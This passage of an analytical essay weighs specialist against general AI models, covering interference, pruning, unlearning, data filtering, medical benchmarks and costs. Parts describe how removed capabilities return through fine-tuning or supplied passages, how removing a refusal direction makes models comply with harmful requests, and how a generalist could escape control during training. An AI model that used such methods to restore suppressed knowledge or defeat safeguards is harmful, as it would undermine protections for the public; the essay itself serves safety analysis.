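The penalty is real, but it does not show that a single model must do worse than a routed one. When the source of the next document is unknown, a model has to divide its probability among the possible sources, and the equation behind the penalty applies to any model, including a routed one. The penalty is also small, at most one bit for a whole document when there are two equally common sources, and in practice the first few words usually reveal the source. Cortes and colleagues also prove that the two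 approaches give identical results for one simple class of models. They report that their routed system did better in experiments with strong interference, which is a better reason to use it than the penalty is.

### When does interference favour specialists?

Interference is most likely to justify a specialist when the network has to be small and the task is rare or unrelated to the others. A model that must run inside a phone or a car may lack the capacity to learn a rare task alongside common ones, and dedicating the whole network to that task avoids this. Interference is a weaker reason to specialise when the model is larger. Kim's results suggest that joint training can work better when data is scarce, at least if the network is big enough to hold all the tasks, because variety makes memorisation less likely.

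Making a model larger does not stop tasks from conflicting over a fixed training budget, and whether sharing that budget helps or hurts a task depends on which other tasks share it. A developer who cares about only one task can gain a lot by dropping whatever interferes with it. In Siboni and Rostami's experiments, models trained on tailored mixtures scored on average 2.4 points lower on the other tasks than models trained on an equal mix, which matters little to someone who will never use those tasks. Finding what interferes does not have to take much computing. For the largest model, 24 short training runs, which took about 22 hours on one chip, were enough to choose mixtures nearly as good as those chosen from the full set of runs.

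The best training for a specialist is often broader than its task. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the mathematics specialist scored 58.5 on a test of graduate-level science questions, while the science specialist scored 53.8. Coding data improves mathematics performance in several of these experiments, so a developer who excluded it to keep a mathematics specialist narrow would probably get a weaker model. This complicates the safety case for specialists, because coding is one of the skills that advocates of bounded systems would most like to leave out.

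For related skills in a reasonably large model, joint and separate training mostly produce scores within a few points of each other, with neither consistently ahead. That difference is too small to justify replacing a generalist with a collection of specialists on performance alone, but it also means the collection need not perform much worse. However, the experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and the five skill specialists, like Kumaresan's, all began as copies of a general model. The results are therefore much weaker evidence about specialists that never had broad training.

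## Can a strong specialist be built without first building a generalist?

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that developers usually make specialists from a general model, as in those experiments, and that the most competent AI systems in any field are general ones. Starting with a general model may be only a convenience. But if some narrow skills are practically impossible to learn without broad training, a world that relied on strong specialists would still have to build generalists first.

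### Learning a skill through its parts

Michaud and colleagues tested this possibility with an artificial task. Each example is a row of bits (zeros and ones). A few *control bits* at the front indicate which subtask to do, and the rest are *task bits*. Each subtask has its own fixed positions among the task bits, and the correct answer is the parity of the bits there, which is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. When several control bits are on, the answer is the parity of the bits at all of those subtasks' positions combined. The network has to learn the positions from examples.

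A small version might have two subtasks and six task bits, 1 0 0 1 1 1. Subtask A uses the first and fourth bits, and subtask B uses the second and sixth.

| Control bits on | Bits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |

The answer to the composite task in the last row is also the parity of the two answers above it, 0 and 1, so a network that can already do A and B only has to combine those two answers.

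The main experiment had four component subtasks, each using 4 of 64 task bits, so the composite task depended on 16 bits. The researchers trained 40 networks on equal numbers of examples of the four components and the composite, and 40 on the composite alone. Of the 40 networks with the broader training, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, typically after fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 trained on the composite alone learned it, although they saw at least as many composite examples.

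The composite is hard to learn directly because partly solving a parity task doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than guessing, since the missing bit is as likely to flip the answer as not. Small changes to the weights therefore hardly affect the loss, and the gradient gives almost no guidance. The components are learnable because there are only about 635,000 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, compared with about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Once the network has learned them, the composite is the parity of four intermediate answers instead of 16 bits.

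Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer of neurons computes the components and the second combines them. Consistent with this, networks with only one such layer learned the composite more slowly and less often, succeeding in 19 of 40 runs. Adding enough neurons to that layer to match the larger network's number of weights did not help (16 of 40). But single-layer networks with broader training still did much better than networks trained on the composite alone, so part of the benefit of broader training must have another source.

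The researchers call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects this strong. They also point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a huge body of text. The "broad" training consisted of five closely related tasks, so the experiment shows that a skill can require its prerequisites, but not that it requires a generalist. A developer who knew the prerequisites could train on those without adding unrelated tasks.

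For parity, that list has four items, but nobody has a list for programming or medical diagnosis, and it could be long. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, model language learning as a hierarchy in which a model acquires an advanced skill only after all its prerequisites on the level below. They assume this hierarchy and do not test it. But if every skill had three prerequisites and none overlapped, a skill four levels up would depend on 81 basic ones. Training on nearly everything is an inefficient way to cover the prerequisites, but it doesn't require anyone to list them.

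### Where domain data is enough

Some strong specialists have had no general training. AlphaFold learned from protein sequences and structures, not from general text. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind system whose developers first trained its language model from scratch in a special-purpose language for geometry. A new model trained on the same data, translated into ordinary language, got the same results on Olympiad problems from 2000 to 2024. The translation also let the developers try fine-tuning a general mathematics model, but training on geometry alone had already worked.

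In protein structure and geometry, unlike programming and law, the data describe the task almost completely, and people can check answers against a measured structure or a proof. A system that takes requests in ordinary language has a harder job, because understanding what a client wants can require knowledge of almost any subject, as translation did for Drexler's well-read translator.

Even when there is enough domain data to train a specialist from scratch, starting from a general model can speed up training. *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (2025) trained specialists on PPG, the optical pulse signal that smartwatches record. Some started from random weights and others from MOMENT, a general model of data that change over time. After 2,000 training steps, the specialists that started from MOMENT were ahead on about 12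 of 15 tasks, with a median gain of 4.6%. MOMENT was useful only as a starting point for training, since its own features were no better for these tasks than those of a random network. The lead was also measured early in training, so the specialists that started from random weights might still catch up.

Training on one domain alone is less promising for language. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compares two ways of producing a domain model. In one, developers pre-train on general web text and add the domain data only during fine-tuning. In the other, they also mix a small share of domain data, such as 2% or 5%, into pre-training. The second method gave better results in the domain and preserved more of the model's general knowledge. But its pre-training still uses mostly general text, and it produces a general model before fine-tuning turns that model into a specialist.

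### Why unwanted skills are hard to cut out

If each skill had its own neurons, a developer could turn a generalist into a specialist by deleting the neurons for the other skills. *Pruning* means removing parts of a trained network while trying to keep a chosen skill. Michaud and colleagues pruned small networks that had learned two composite parity tasks with no components in common. They switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much the loss on the wanted task changed, and deleted the neurons that changed the loss least.

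Pruning quickly reduced performance on the wanted task, but 1,000 steps of further training could restore it. That was too little training to learn the task from scratch, so pruning must have left much of the machinery for it intact. Often some of the machinery for the unwanted task survived too, and a little training restored part of that skill. The outcome depended heavily on the network's random starting point, and in some networks pruning removed the unwanted skill permanently.

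Skills that share neurons in this way are *entangled*. Ordinary training does nothing to keep a network's skills separate. A network may also have to represent more features than it has neurons, so each feature involves many neurons and each neuron helps represent many features. Entanglement is different from gradient conflict, because two tasks can help each other during training and still be hard to separate afterwards. The sharing that produces positive transfer probably makes them harder to separate.

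Further training can tidy a network up before pruning. Michaud and colleagues trained the parity networks on the wanted task while minimising

loss on the wanted task + λ × (sum of the sizes of all neurons)

The size of a neuron is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty treats each neuron's weights as a group, training reduces it most easily by shrinking whole neurons to zero. After 10,000 steps with this penalty, the researchers could prune more aggressively and no longer recover the unwanted task. In a real language model, the same penalty made pruning less damaging but slightly worsened performance.

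*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) measured how entanglement between subjects affects what a model loses when it is made to forget one of them. The researchers trained six language models on the same Wikipedia articles, using a technique that separates biology from other subjects for a share of training that ranged from none to all. They then made each model forget biology by three methods. For the same amount of forgetting, the least entangled models lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the most entangled one under two of the methods. Under the third, they lost about three-quarters as much, and the margins of error overlapped. The researchers acknowledge that the technique may have changed more than entanglement, but the data and the forgetting methods were the same for all six models.

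### Pruning, distillation and starting from scratch

Michaud and colleagues next compared ways of making a small specialist, first with images of handwritten digits. The general network, with two layers of 1,200 neurons, recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. The specialists had to recognise only even digits with at least 97% accuracy. The researchers pruned the general network, distilled it into new small networks, and trained other small networks from scratch. For a given number of neurons, pruning needed fewer training examples than either alternative, and only pruning consistently reached 97% with fewer than 25 neurons.

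The second comparison used a more realistic task, predicting the next token in Python code. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and retrained the remaining network on Python. They also trained new networks on Python alone and distilled others from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned models did substantially better than either of the other kinds. The researchers consider this result tentative, partly because they did not tune the training settings for each model size.

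In both comparisons, the pruned network's data total leaves out what was used to train the generalist. The experiments therefore show that pruning needs less data than training from scratch when a generalist already exists. Training from scratch can also work, since the digit networks trained that way reached the target when they had enough neurons.

Deleting parts of the Python model at random worked about as well as deleting the least relevant parts, once the model had been retrained enough. In one comparison, the researchers removed half the neurons and a fifth of the model's internal dimensions. After 5,365 retraining steps, the model pruned by relevance had returned to the original loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model had reached 1.301. Evidently the relevance scores did not correspond to a separate set of "Python neurons", and retraining repaired the damage in both cases.

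This is a problem for safety, because random deletion cannot single out unwanted skills. The researchers did not measure skills outside the target domain in either the digit or the Python experiments, so the pruned models could be much smaller without being much narrower. Choosing carefully which parts to remove may matter more when the aim is to forget something specific. *PruneForget* (2026) uses the data that an image model should forget to decide which parts to remove, and finds this more effective than pruning and forgetting separately. But the developer must specify what the model should forget, and for a true specialist that is almost everything outside its domain.

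### Leaving dangerous subjects out

A broad model that lacks knowledge of a few carefully chosen subjects may be enough to protect against misuse. Developers can filter a dangerous subject out of the training data or use *unlearning* to suppress it in a model that has already learned it. One common unlearning method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity towards random values when the model processes text on that subject and keeps the activity unchanged on other text.

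*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these filtering experiments, which trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of documents by discarding any that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions about such threats but no visibly worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training withstood.

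O'Brien and colleagues do not consider this a large amount in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and continuing it would have cost little more. They think finding good training material would be the greater obstacle. The dataset they used is a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge, and making it, its companion datasets and the tests reportedly cost more than $200,000.

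Discarding whole documents also wastes harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Document filtering was weaker, matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and kept its abilities in most other subjects, though it was slightly worse at biology. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

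Filters inevitably miss some material. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, dealt with this by reserving a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights, which the researchers set to zero after training. In a related experiment that removed Spanish from a bilingual model, unlabelled Spanish text also mostly changed the reserved part, so labelling mistakes did less harm than they do with filtering. The biology version needed about 5% more computation. The method can prevent entanglement, but developers have to choose the subject before training.

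### How quickly removed abilities return

Unlearning is the easiest of these methods to undo. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a mixture that was half biology until the models predicted biology text as well as one from which biology had never been removed. This took 13 million tokens of biology after unlearning with RMU, 85 million after filtering out biology articles, and 92 million after deleting the reserved weights. In their largest model, Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as many tokens to undo token filtering as to undo RMU. They conclude that once a base model has a capability, it is extremely hard to remove.

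Distilling a model into a new network after unlearning may make the unlearning more robust, because the new network does not inherit the old one's weights. O'Brien and colleagues describe a proof of concept by Lee and others in which distillation robustly suppressed a capability. The models had at most 500 million parameters, and the attempts to retrain them lasted no more than 500 steps. Still, the result suggests that pruning, though it costs less, could be less safe, because a pruned network keeps some of the generalist's weights.

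In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) did this besides filtering medical documents out of the pre-training text: after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how much medical text, in millions of tokens, each model then needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
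|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning (RMU) | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pre-training | 0.39 | 2.09 |

Retraining restored performance under every method, but retraining the larger model took about 20 times as many tokens after suppression (2.09 million) as after document filtering (0.10 million, roughly the length of a novel). Suppression's advantage grew with model size. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pre-training data.

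These figures look much worse than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested factual knowledge with exam questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, and a model can probably get better at that by learning their style and vocabulary before it knows much medicine. Comparisons between methods within one experiment are therefore more reliable than the absolute numbers. None of the experiments used truly dangerous knowledge, and all the models were far smaller than the leading ones.

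An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer along with the question, the models used it well. A safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of the forbidden subject prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages. A filtered model with a search engine could therefore regain some of the missing information, at least where it is public.

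Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while tendencies such as abusiveness or a willingness to help with harmful requests do not depend on precise knowledge. Persuasion and deception, which could both help an AI system escape control, are probably closer to such tendencies than to precise facts. Novels, advertisements and political speeches are full of both, and a developer could hardly remove them all and still have a useful language model.

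### The generalist still exists

Of all these methods, only training on domain data avoids building a generalist. Filtering produces a generalist that lacks certain subjects. Pruning, unlearning and distillation from a general model all start with a complete generalist. Shilov and colleagues' method produces two versions of a model, which they present as an advantage because trusted researchers could use the complete version while everyone else received the reduced one. Safety then depends on restricting the complete version to those researchers.

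A developer who makes specialists from a generalist still builds the generalist and limits only what gets deployed. This can still prevent a good deal of misuse, because most people can't misuse a generalist they can't access, unless someone steals or leaks it. It can also prevent accidents that the generalist would have caused in everyday use. It does much less to prevent loss of control, because the generalist still has to run on its developer's computers during training and testing, and again whenever it teaches a specialist by distillation. If it were capable of escaping human control, it could do so without ever being deployed.

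Pruning a model that anyone can already download doesn't create a new generalist. But if the best programming specialist has to come from a generalist that programs at least as well, demand for better specialists becomes a reason to build better generalists. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) studies a method in which developers train one model on everything, copy it, and train each copy on a different group of subjects. The paper is meant to show that a small amount of joint training is enough. If that held for demanding skills, the shared model could be far less capable than the specialists trained from it, and demand for specialists would be less of a reason to build better generalists.

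Michaud and colleagues raise a more basic uncertainty about what general models learn. A general model's abilities may come from many separate, task-specific mechanisms, in which case developers should in principle be able to transfer a few of them to a specialist and leave the rest behind. Or the abilities may come largely from a single general method of solving problems. A specialist as strong as the generalist would then need that method too, and it might take only a little further training to apply it to other tasks.

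## How much performance and money does specialisation cost or save?

Researchers have compared specialist and general AI models more often in medicine than in any other field. General models win easily in some tests, while in others a fairly small medical model beats the leading generalists. Most of this apparent contradiction comes from differences in the size of the specialist, the age of the general model it was built from, the kind of test, and whether the specialist is compared with that same base model or the best generalist available.

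### Medical models against the best generalists

A few years ago, small specialist models performed well. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that models with 345 million parameters, trained on hospital notes, substantially outperformed general models given only a prompt and a few examples.

General models have improved a lot since then. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 real cases from online medical communities, using an automated grader to check each answer against criteria taken from a physician's reply. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a general model, came first with 39.2%, while MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google with 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9%.

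Those two numbers overstate how much performance is lost by specialising, because MedGemma is small and was far from the best specialist in the test. Baichuan M3, a Chinese medical model with 235 billion parameters, scored 25.6%, ahead of Google's general Gemini 3 Pro at 18.3%. Yan and colleagues think the generalists lead because of their scale. But scale can't be the only reason, because an open general model with 120 billion parameters scored 25.0%, also beating Gemini 3 Pro, which is presumably much larger.

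The age of the base model matters too. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) compares models' answers with those of human specialists in meetings about cancer patients. Three of the four medical models ranked at the bottom. The fourth, Meditron3-70B, only matched a general model a fifth of its size, but it was built on a general model from 2024, and the models it was compared with were much newer. *BRIDGE* (2025) also found that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts on text from clinical practice. It attributes this partly to outdated base models and training data mostly from journal articles instead of patient records.

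A specialist can therefore lose its lead as newer general models improve. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 models on a large collection of medical tests. Baichuan M2, the smaller predecessor of Baichuan M3, outscored the general model it was built from, though it had the advantage of reasoning at length before answering. But a newer general model of about the same size scored slightly higher than Baichuan M2 on tasks with checkable answers.

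### The same model before and after specialising

Comparing a specialist with its own base model removes the differences in size and age. Several groups have compared MedGemma 27B with Gemma 3 27B, the general model Google built it from. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions and HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. *CareMedEval dataset* (Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues, 2025) used a French exam in which medical students identify the strengths and flaws of research papers.

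| Test | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sets of multiple-choice medical questions (average score) | 58.7% | 66.0% | Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues |
| Medical tasks with checkable answers (average win rate against other models) | 46.1% | 50.2% | Warner and colleagues |
| Critical reading of research papers (exactly correct answers) | 27% | 28% | Bonzi and colleagues |
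| Health conversations (HealthBench score) | 55.4% | 54.8% | Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues |

Specialising helped a lot with medical exam questions but hardly at all with conversations or critical reading. It didn't help with photographs of wounds either. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) found that neither of the two MedGemma versions it tested beat Gemma 3, while ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1%. A specialist can even do worse than the general model it came from. In the critical-reading exam, an 8-billion-parameter medical model got 13% of questions exactly right, compared with 19% for its base model.

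The right comparison for a specialist model depends on the buyer. A hospital that can't send patient data outside the building has to run a model on its own computers, so it should compare a medical model with a general model of the same size. A clinic that can buy access to any model should compare the specialist with the best generalist on sale, which is much harder to beat.

### Where medical specialists win

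The benefit of specialising KMed-31B, a medical model from November 2026, depended heavily on the kind of test. Its developers trained Google's general-purpose Gemma 4 31B partly on simulated consultations, rewarding answers that met written criteria. KMed-31B beat the leading generalists in the comparison on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 especially difficult conversations that is marked in a similar way. On published clinical cases that ask for a diagnosis or the next step in treatment, it was no better than Gemma 4 31B.

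| | HealthBench Hard | Published clinical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (base model) | 23.8% | 78.0% |
| KMed-31B | 51.5% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.3% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.1% | 87.7% |

Part of the HealthBench result may be due to longer answers, which tend to meet more criteria, and correcting for length changes the ranking. Even so, the model gained nearly 28 points on one medical test and nothing on another, which suggests that it learned something narrower than medicine in general.

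Doctors have also rated specialised products highly. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare answers without knowing which system wrote them. OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, beat GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on accuracy, usefulness, completeness and two measures of sourcing. On accuracy, its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 25 percentage points.

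But the 620 main questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company sent out the surveys. On questions from HealthBench, the lead in accuracy shrank to 14 points. Feng and colleagues credit engineering and customisation for a particular group of users, and add that general models could serve similar purposes. This is good evidence for specialised products, but a specialised product can be built on a model with broad competence.

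The same caution applies to Doctorina, a clinical system. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared it with physicians and four general models in 150 invented primary-care consultations in Polish. Doctorina's first-choice diagnosis was right 82% of the time, against 57% for the physicians, and it also ranked above every general model. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better than Doctorina at managing the patient's care.

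Specialists might also lead in particular branches of medicine. *MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on difficult cases with scans, microscope images and laboratory results. In cardiology and respiratory medicine, three medical models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 64.1%, compared with 60.0% for the leading commercial models. But across all fields, the best medical model scored 37.8% and the best generalist 63.5%.

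I would not build much on the cardiology result.

The percentages could come from as few as 13 cases. With 13 cases, the medical models would have averaged 8.3 correct diagnoses and the commercial models 7.8.

A buyer may not have to choose between specialist and generalist models. In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined general language models with specialist medical models on three clinical decision-making tasks, and the combination significantly outperformed either type alone. The specialists analysed particular kinds of medical data, and the system brought in a clinician when its uncertainty was too high. This supports using specialists, but the combined system still needs a generalist.

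### Outside medicine

Generalist models can quickly overtake specialists, as happened in competitive programming. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI trained a version of its o1 model further on programming and added hand-designed strategies for choosing which solutions to submit. This specialised system outperformed o1 and placed in the 49th percentile. OpenAI's next general reasoning model, o3, later reached the gold-medal standard on the same problems without those strategies.

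Specialists have stayed more competitive with generalists where the output isn't text. AlphaFold predicts the positions of atoms, and weather models predict temperatures, winds and pressures across the globe. In Google DeepMind's own tests, GenCast, the weather model it published in 2024, beat the leading conventional ensemble forecast on 97% of measures. GenCast's main competitor was a physics simulation because general language models do not normally produce global forecasts themselves. A general agent that needs a forecast can run the weather model, much as it can use a chess engine to choose moves.

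These fields also have plenty of measurements and clear ways to score an answer. Some medical tasks, such as reading heart traces, are similar. Many others depend on conversation, judgement and knowledge of ordinary life, and broad training has more opportunity to help with those.

### What a model loses when it specialises

Fine-tuning a model for medicine can damage its other abilities. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning six general models on the same 534,000 medical examples. They tested each model before and after on five medical benchmarks and three general ones covering broad knowledge, school science and following precise instructions.

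| Base model | Change in medical average (points) | Change in general average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | +6.2 | −10.9 |
| Apertus 8B | +5.9 | −13.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | +7.0 | +1.4 |
| EuroLLM 22B | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| EuroLLM 9B | +2.9 | −5.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 | −6.5 |

Four of the six models lost general ability, and all four lost more than they gained in medicine. The other two scored higher on general tests, mostly because they formatted their answers differently. On one general test, for example, the scoring program could not read 41% of EuroLLM 22B's answers before the medical training and 2% afterwards.

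Most of the loss was in instruction following, where the larger Apertus model fell by 20.5 points and the smaller one by 31.4. Some of the loss therefore affects the specialist's own job, because a hospital probably cares whether its medical model keeps a summary to one page when asked, even though it may not care whether the model can still answer geology questions. On HealthBench, communication quality fell in four of the six models even though their total scores rose.

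These losses depend heavily on the training method. In the two Apertus models, using a different AI model to write the training answers recovered about a third of the lost ability to follow instructions. MedGemma lost 1.9 points on the same general tests, less than a third of what Gemma 3 lost under the *MeditronFO* training. KMed-31B's developers trained separate specialists for different kinds of medical task and distilled them into one model. In the version of KMed-31B that answers without a long reasoning stage, scores on six general tests changed by between −2.7 and +3.2 points.

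Specialisation can lower a model's general scores without making it narrow. The larger Apertus model's average on the general tests fell after its medical training, but was still 42.7%. A drop in general scores therefore doesn't guarantee the safety benefits that advocates of bounded systems want.

### When does a specialist pay for itself?

The computing for fine-tuning a specialist can be cheap. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used 199 chip-hours to train the larger Apertus model and 804 for all six models. At $2 an hour, the price Warner and colleagues assume for a similar chip, this comes to about $400 and $1,600. Those sums exclude the base models, the preparation of the training examples, the clinicians' time and the testing. For a commercial medical product, the people and the testing would probably cost far more than the chips.

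A specialist is not always cheaper to run, either. Warner and colleagues found that Baichuan M3 cost noticeably less per question than its general base model, because it wrote less before answering. But the best open general model in their comparison, though free to download, cost more per question than the cheapest commercial generalists, which also scored higher. It used more than five times as many tokens as GPT-5.2.

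Whether the saving justifies the investment depends on how often people use the specialist:

uses needed to break even = cost of building the specialist ÷ saving per use

Suppose a specialist costs $2 million to build and 1 cent per use, while a generalist does the job equally well for 10 cents per use. The specialist saves 9 cents each time, so it pays for itself after about 22 million uses.

| Uses per year | Time to break even |
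|---|---|
| 100 million | 12 weeks |
| 10 million | 2.2 years |
| 1 million | 22 years |
| 10,000 | 2,200 years |

A specialist for a common task, such as summarising medical notes, could quickly get enough uses to recover the money spent on it. One for a task that comes up only 10,000 times a year never will, however well it performs. If newer models make a specialist obsolete after two years, it needs about 30,000 uses a day to break even in that time.

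The result depends heavily on the generalist's price. If competition cuts that price from 10 cents to 4, the saving falls to 3 cents per use and the break-even point rises to 67 million uses. Small differences in quality can matter even more. If the specialist makes one extra mistake per thousand uses and each mistake costs $100 to fix, the extra mistakes cost 10 cents per use and cancel the entire saving. If the specialist makes fewer mistakes than the generalist, that adds to the saving, and in medicine it could easily be worth more than cheaper computing.

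### Fifty specialists instead of one

Replacing a generalist takes many specialists. At the same hypothetical prices, 50 specialists cost $100 million and break even after about 1.1 billion uses in total. If they are used 1.25 billion times over their lifetimes, they save $112.5 million in running costs, a net gain of $12.5 million.

If every task is equally common, each specialist gets 25 million uses and just about pays for itself. Real demand is likely to be much less even. If the second most common task comes up half as often as the first, the third one-third as often, and so on, only the 12 most common tasks reach the 22 million uses a specialist needs to break even. The other 38 specialists cost $76 million and save about $35 million.

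An owner who cared only about money would build those 12 specialists and leave the other 38 tasks to a generalist, for a net gain of about $54 million. In this example, doing without the generalist by building all 50 specialists would cost about $41 million more. Someone who thinks generalists are dangerous might consider that well worth paying.

The calculation omits several costs:

- **Upkeep.** Medical guidelines change and base models improve, so each specialist needs new training and new tests. If this costs $500,000 a year, the first 5.6 million uses each year only cover the upkeep.
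- **Routing.** Something has to send each request to the right specialist. If 1% of requests go to the wrong one and each mistake costs $5 to fix, the average saving drops from 9 cents to 4, and the break-even point for one specialist rises from 22 million uses to 50 million.
- **The base model.** The $2 million assumes that somebody else has already paid for a general model to start from. If nobody built generalists any more, developers would have to train each specialist from scratch or share the cost of a more limited base.

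### Jobs that nobody foresaw

The portfolio also cannot handle requests that fit none of its 50 tasks. Suppose such requests add another 2%, or 25 million, to the total. A generalist could attempt them for $2.5 million. Having people handle them at $5 each would cost $125 million, which is more than the portfolio's entire saving in running costs. If nobody handles them, the value of that work is lost.

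These requests are hard to plan for because many are individually rare. A doctor might want to compare a patient's unusual symptoms with a report in Portuguese, check the report's statistics and write to an insurer about the result. Separate specialists might cover translation, statistics and letters, but somebody still has to notice that the job needs all three and pass the details between them. A request can also be new to everyone, as in the first weeks of an epidemic.

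Drexler proposed building new services on demand for requests that the portfolio doesn't cover. This could work well for a lasting need, especially if fine-tuning stays as cheap as it was for the *MeditronFO* models, but it makes little sense for a one-off job needed the same day. Leaving such a job undone isn't always a loss, because a generalist may do it badly, and in medicine a bad attempt can be worse than none. But a portfolio's owner who wants to cover the remaining requests must pay people to handle them or keep a generalist in reserve, and the generalist brings back some of the risk that the portfolio was supposed to remove.

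## Does specialising a general model make it safer?

Nearly all the specialists in a portfolio would be fine-tuned generalists, which usually still know most of what they knew before fine-tuning. Their safety therefore depends, like a generalist's, on the training that taught them to refuse harmful requests and behave decently. Specialising can weaken the effects of that training. If the new data are bad enough, it can also make a model malicious on subjects unrelated to those data.

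### How harmless data can weaken a safeguard

Developers add safety training after pre-training, for instance by rewarding the model when it declines to explain how to make a poison. The model keeps its knowledge of chemistry but learns to refuse certain requests. If a company then fine-tunes it on ten thousand medical questions, each followed by a helpful answer, the loss does not penalise damage to those refusals. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken them, as it can any other skill that the new data leave out.

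*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) cites two findings that help explain why specialising a model so easily damages its safety. One is that safety training is often "shallow", mainly affecting the first few tokens of a reply. A model that starts with "I can't" will usually refuse, so training that makes it more likely to start with an answer may be enough to stop it refusing. The other is that safety and general ability are entangled in the model's weights, so developers can't simply freeze a separate set of safety weights and train the rest.

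Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, looked inside a Llama 2 model before and after medical fine-tuning. They measured its refusal direction, which researchers find by recording a model's internal activity on many requests:

refusal direction = average activity on harmful requests − average activity on harmless requests

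Adding this direction to a model's activity tends to make it refuse harmless requests, and removing it tends to make it comply with harmful ones. After the medical training, harmful and harmless requests were harder to tell apart along this direction, and the layer under study contributed about a quarter less to it. Almost all of that drop came from changes in the output of earlier layers rather than changes to the layer's own weights, so the mechanism for refusing had largely survived but was receiving a weaker input.

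### Measuring the loss

The clearest controlled evidence comes from *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of medical ethics. The researchers took 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association and had language models write requests that would violate them. An automated attacker spread each request over a conversation that began innocently and then presented the harmful part as academic or fictional. Two other models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), and their scores agreed fairly well with human annotators' scores. Most of the medical models in the test differ from the general ones in size and age as well as training. The exception is II-Medical, whose developers fine-tuned it from Qwen3 at two sizes.

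| Parameters | Qwen3 (general) | II-Medical (specialist) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 5.60 | 4.50 |
| 32 billion | 6.40 | 4.85 |

Larger models scored higher in every family that Liu and colleagues tested, but here the large specialist scored lower than the small generalist, so medical training more than cancelled the benefit of size. Six medical models got through only 14% to 36% of the Japanese conversations without a reply scoring 2 or less, while most of the commercial generalists got through more than 85%. The medical models did even worse in English, at 8% to 16%.

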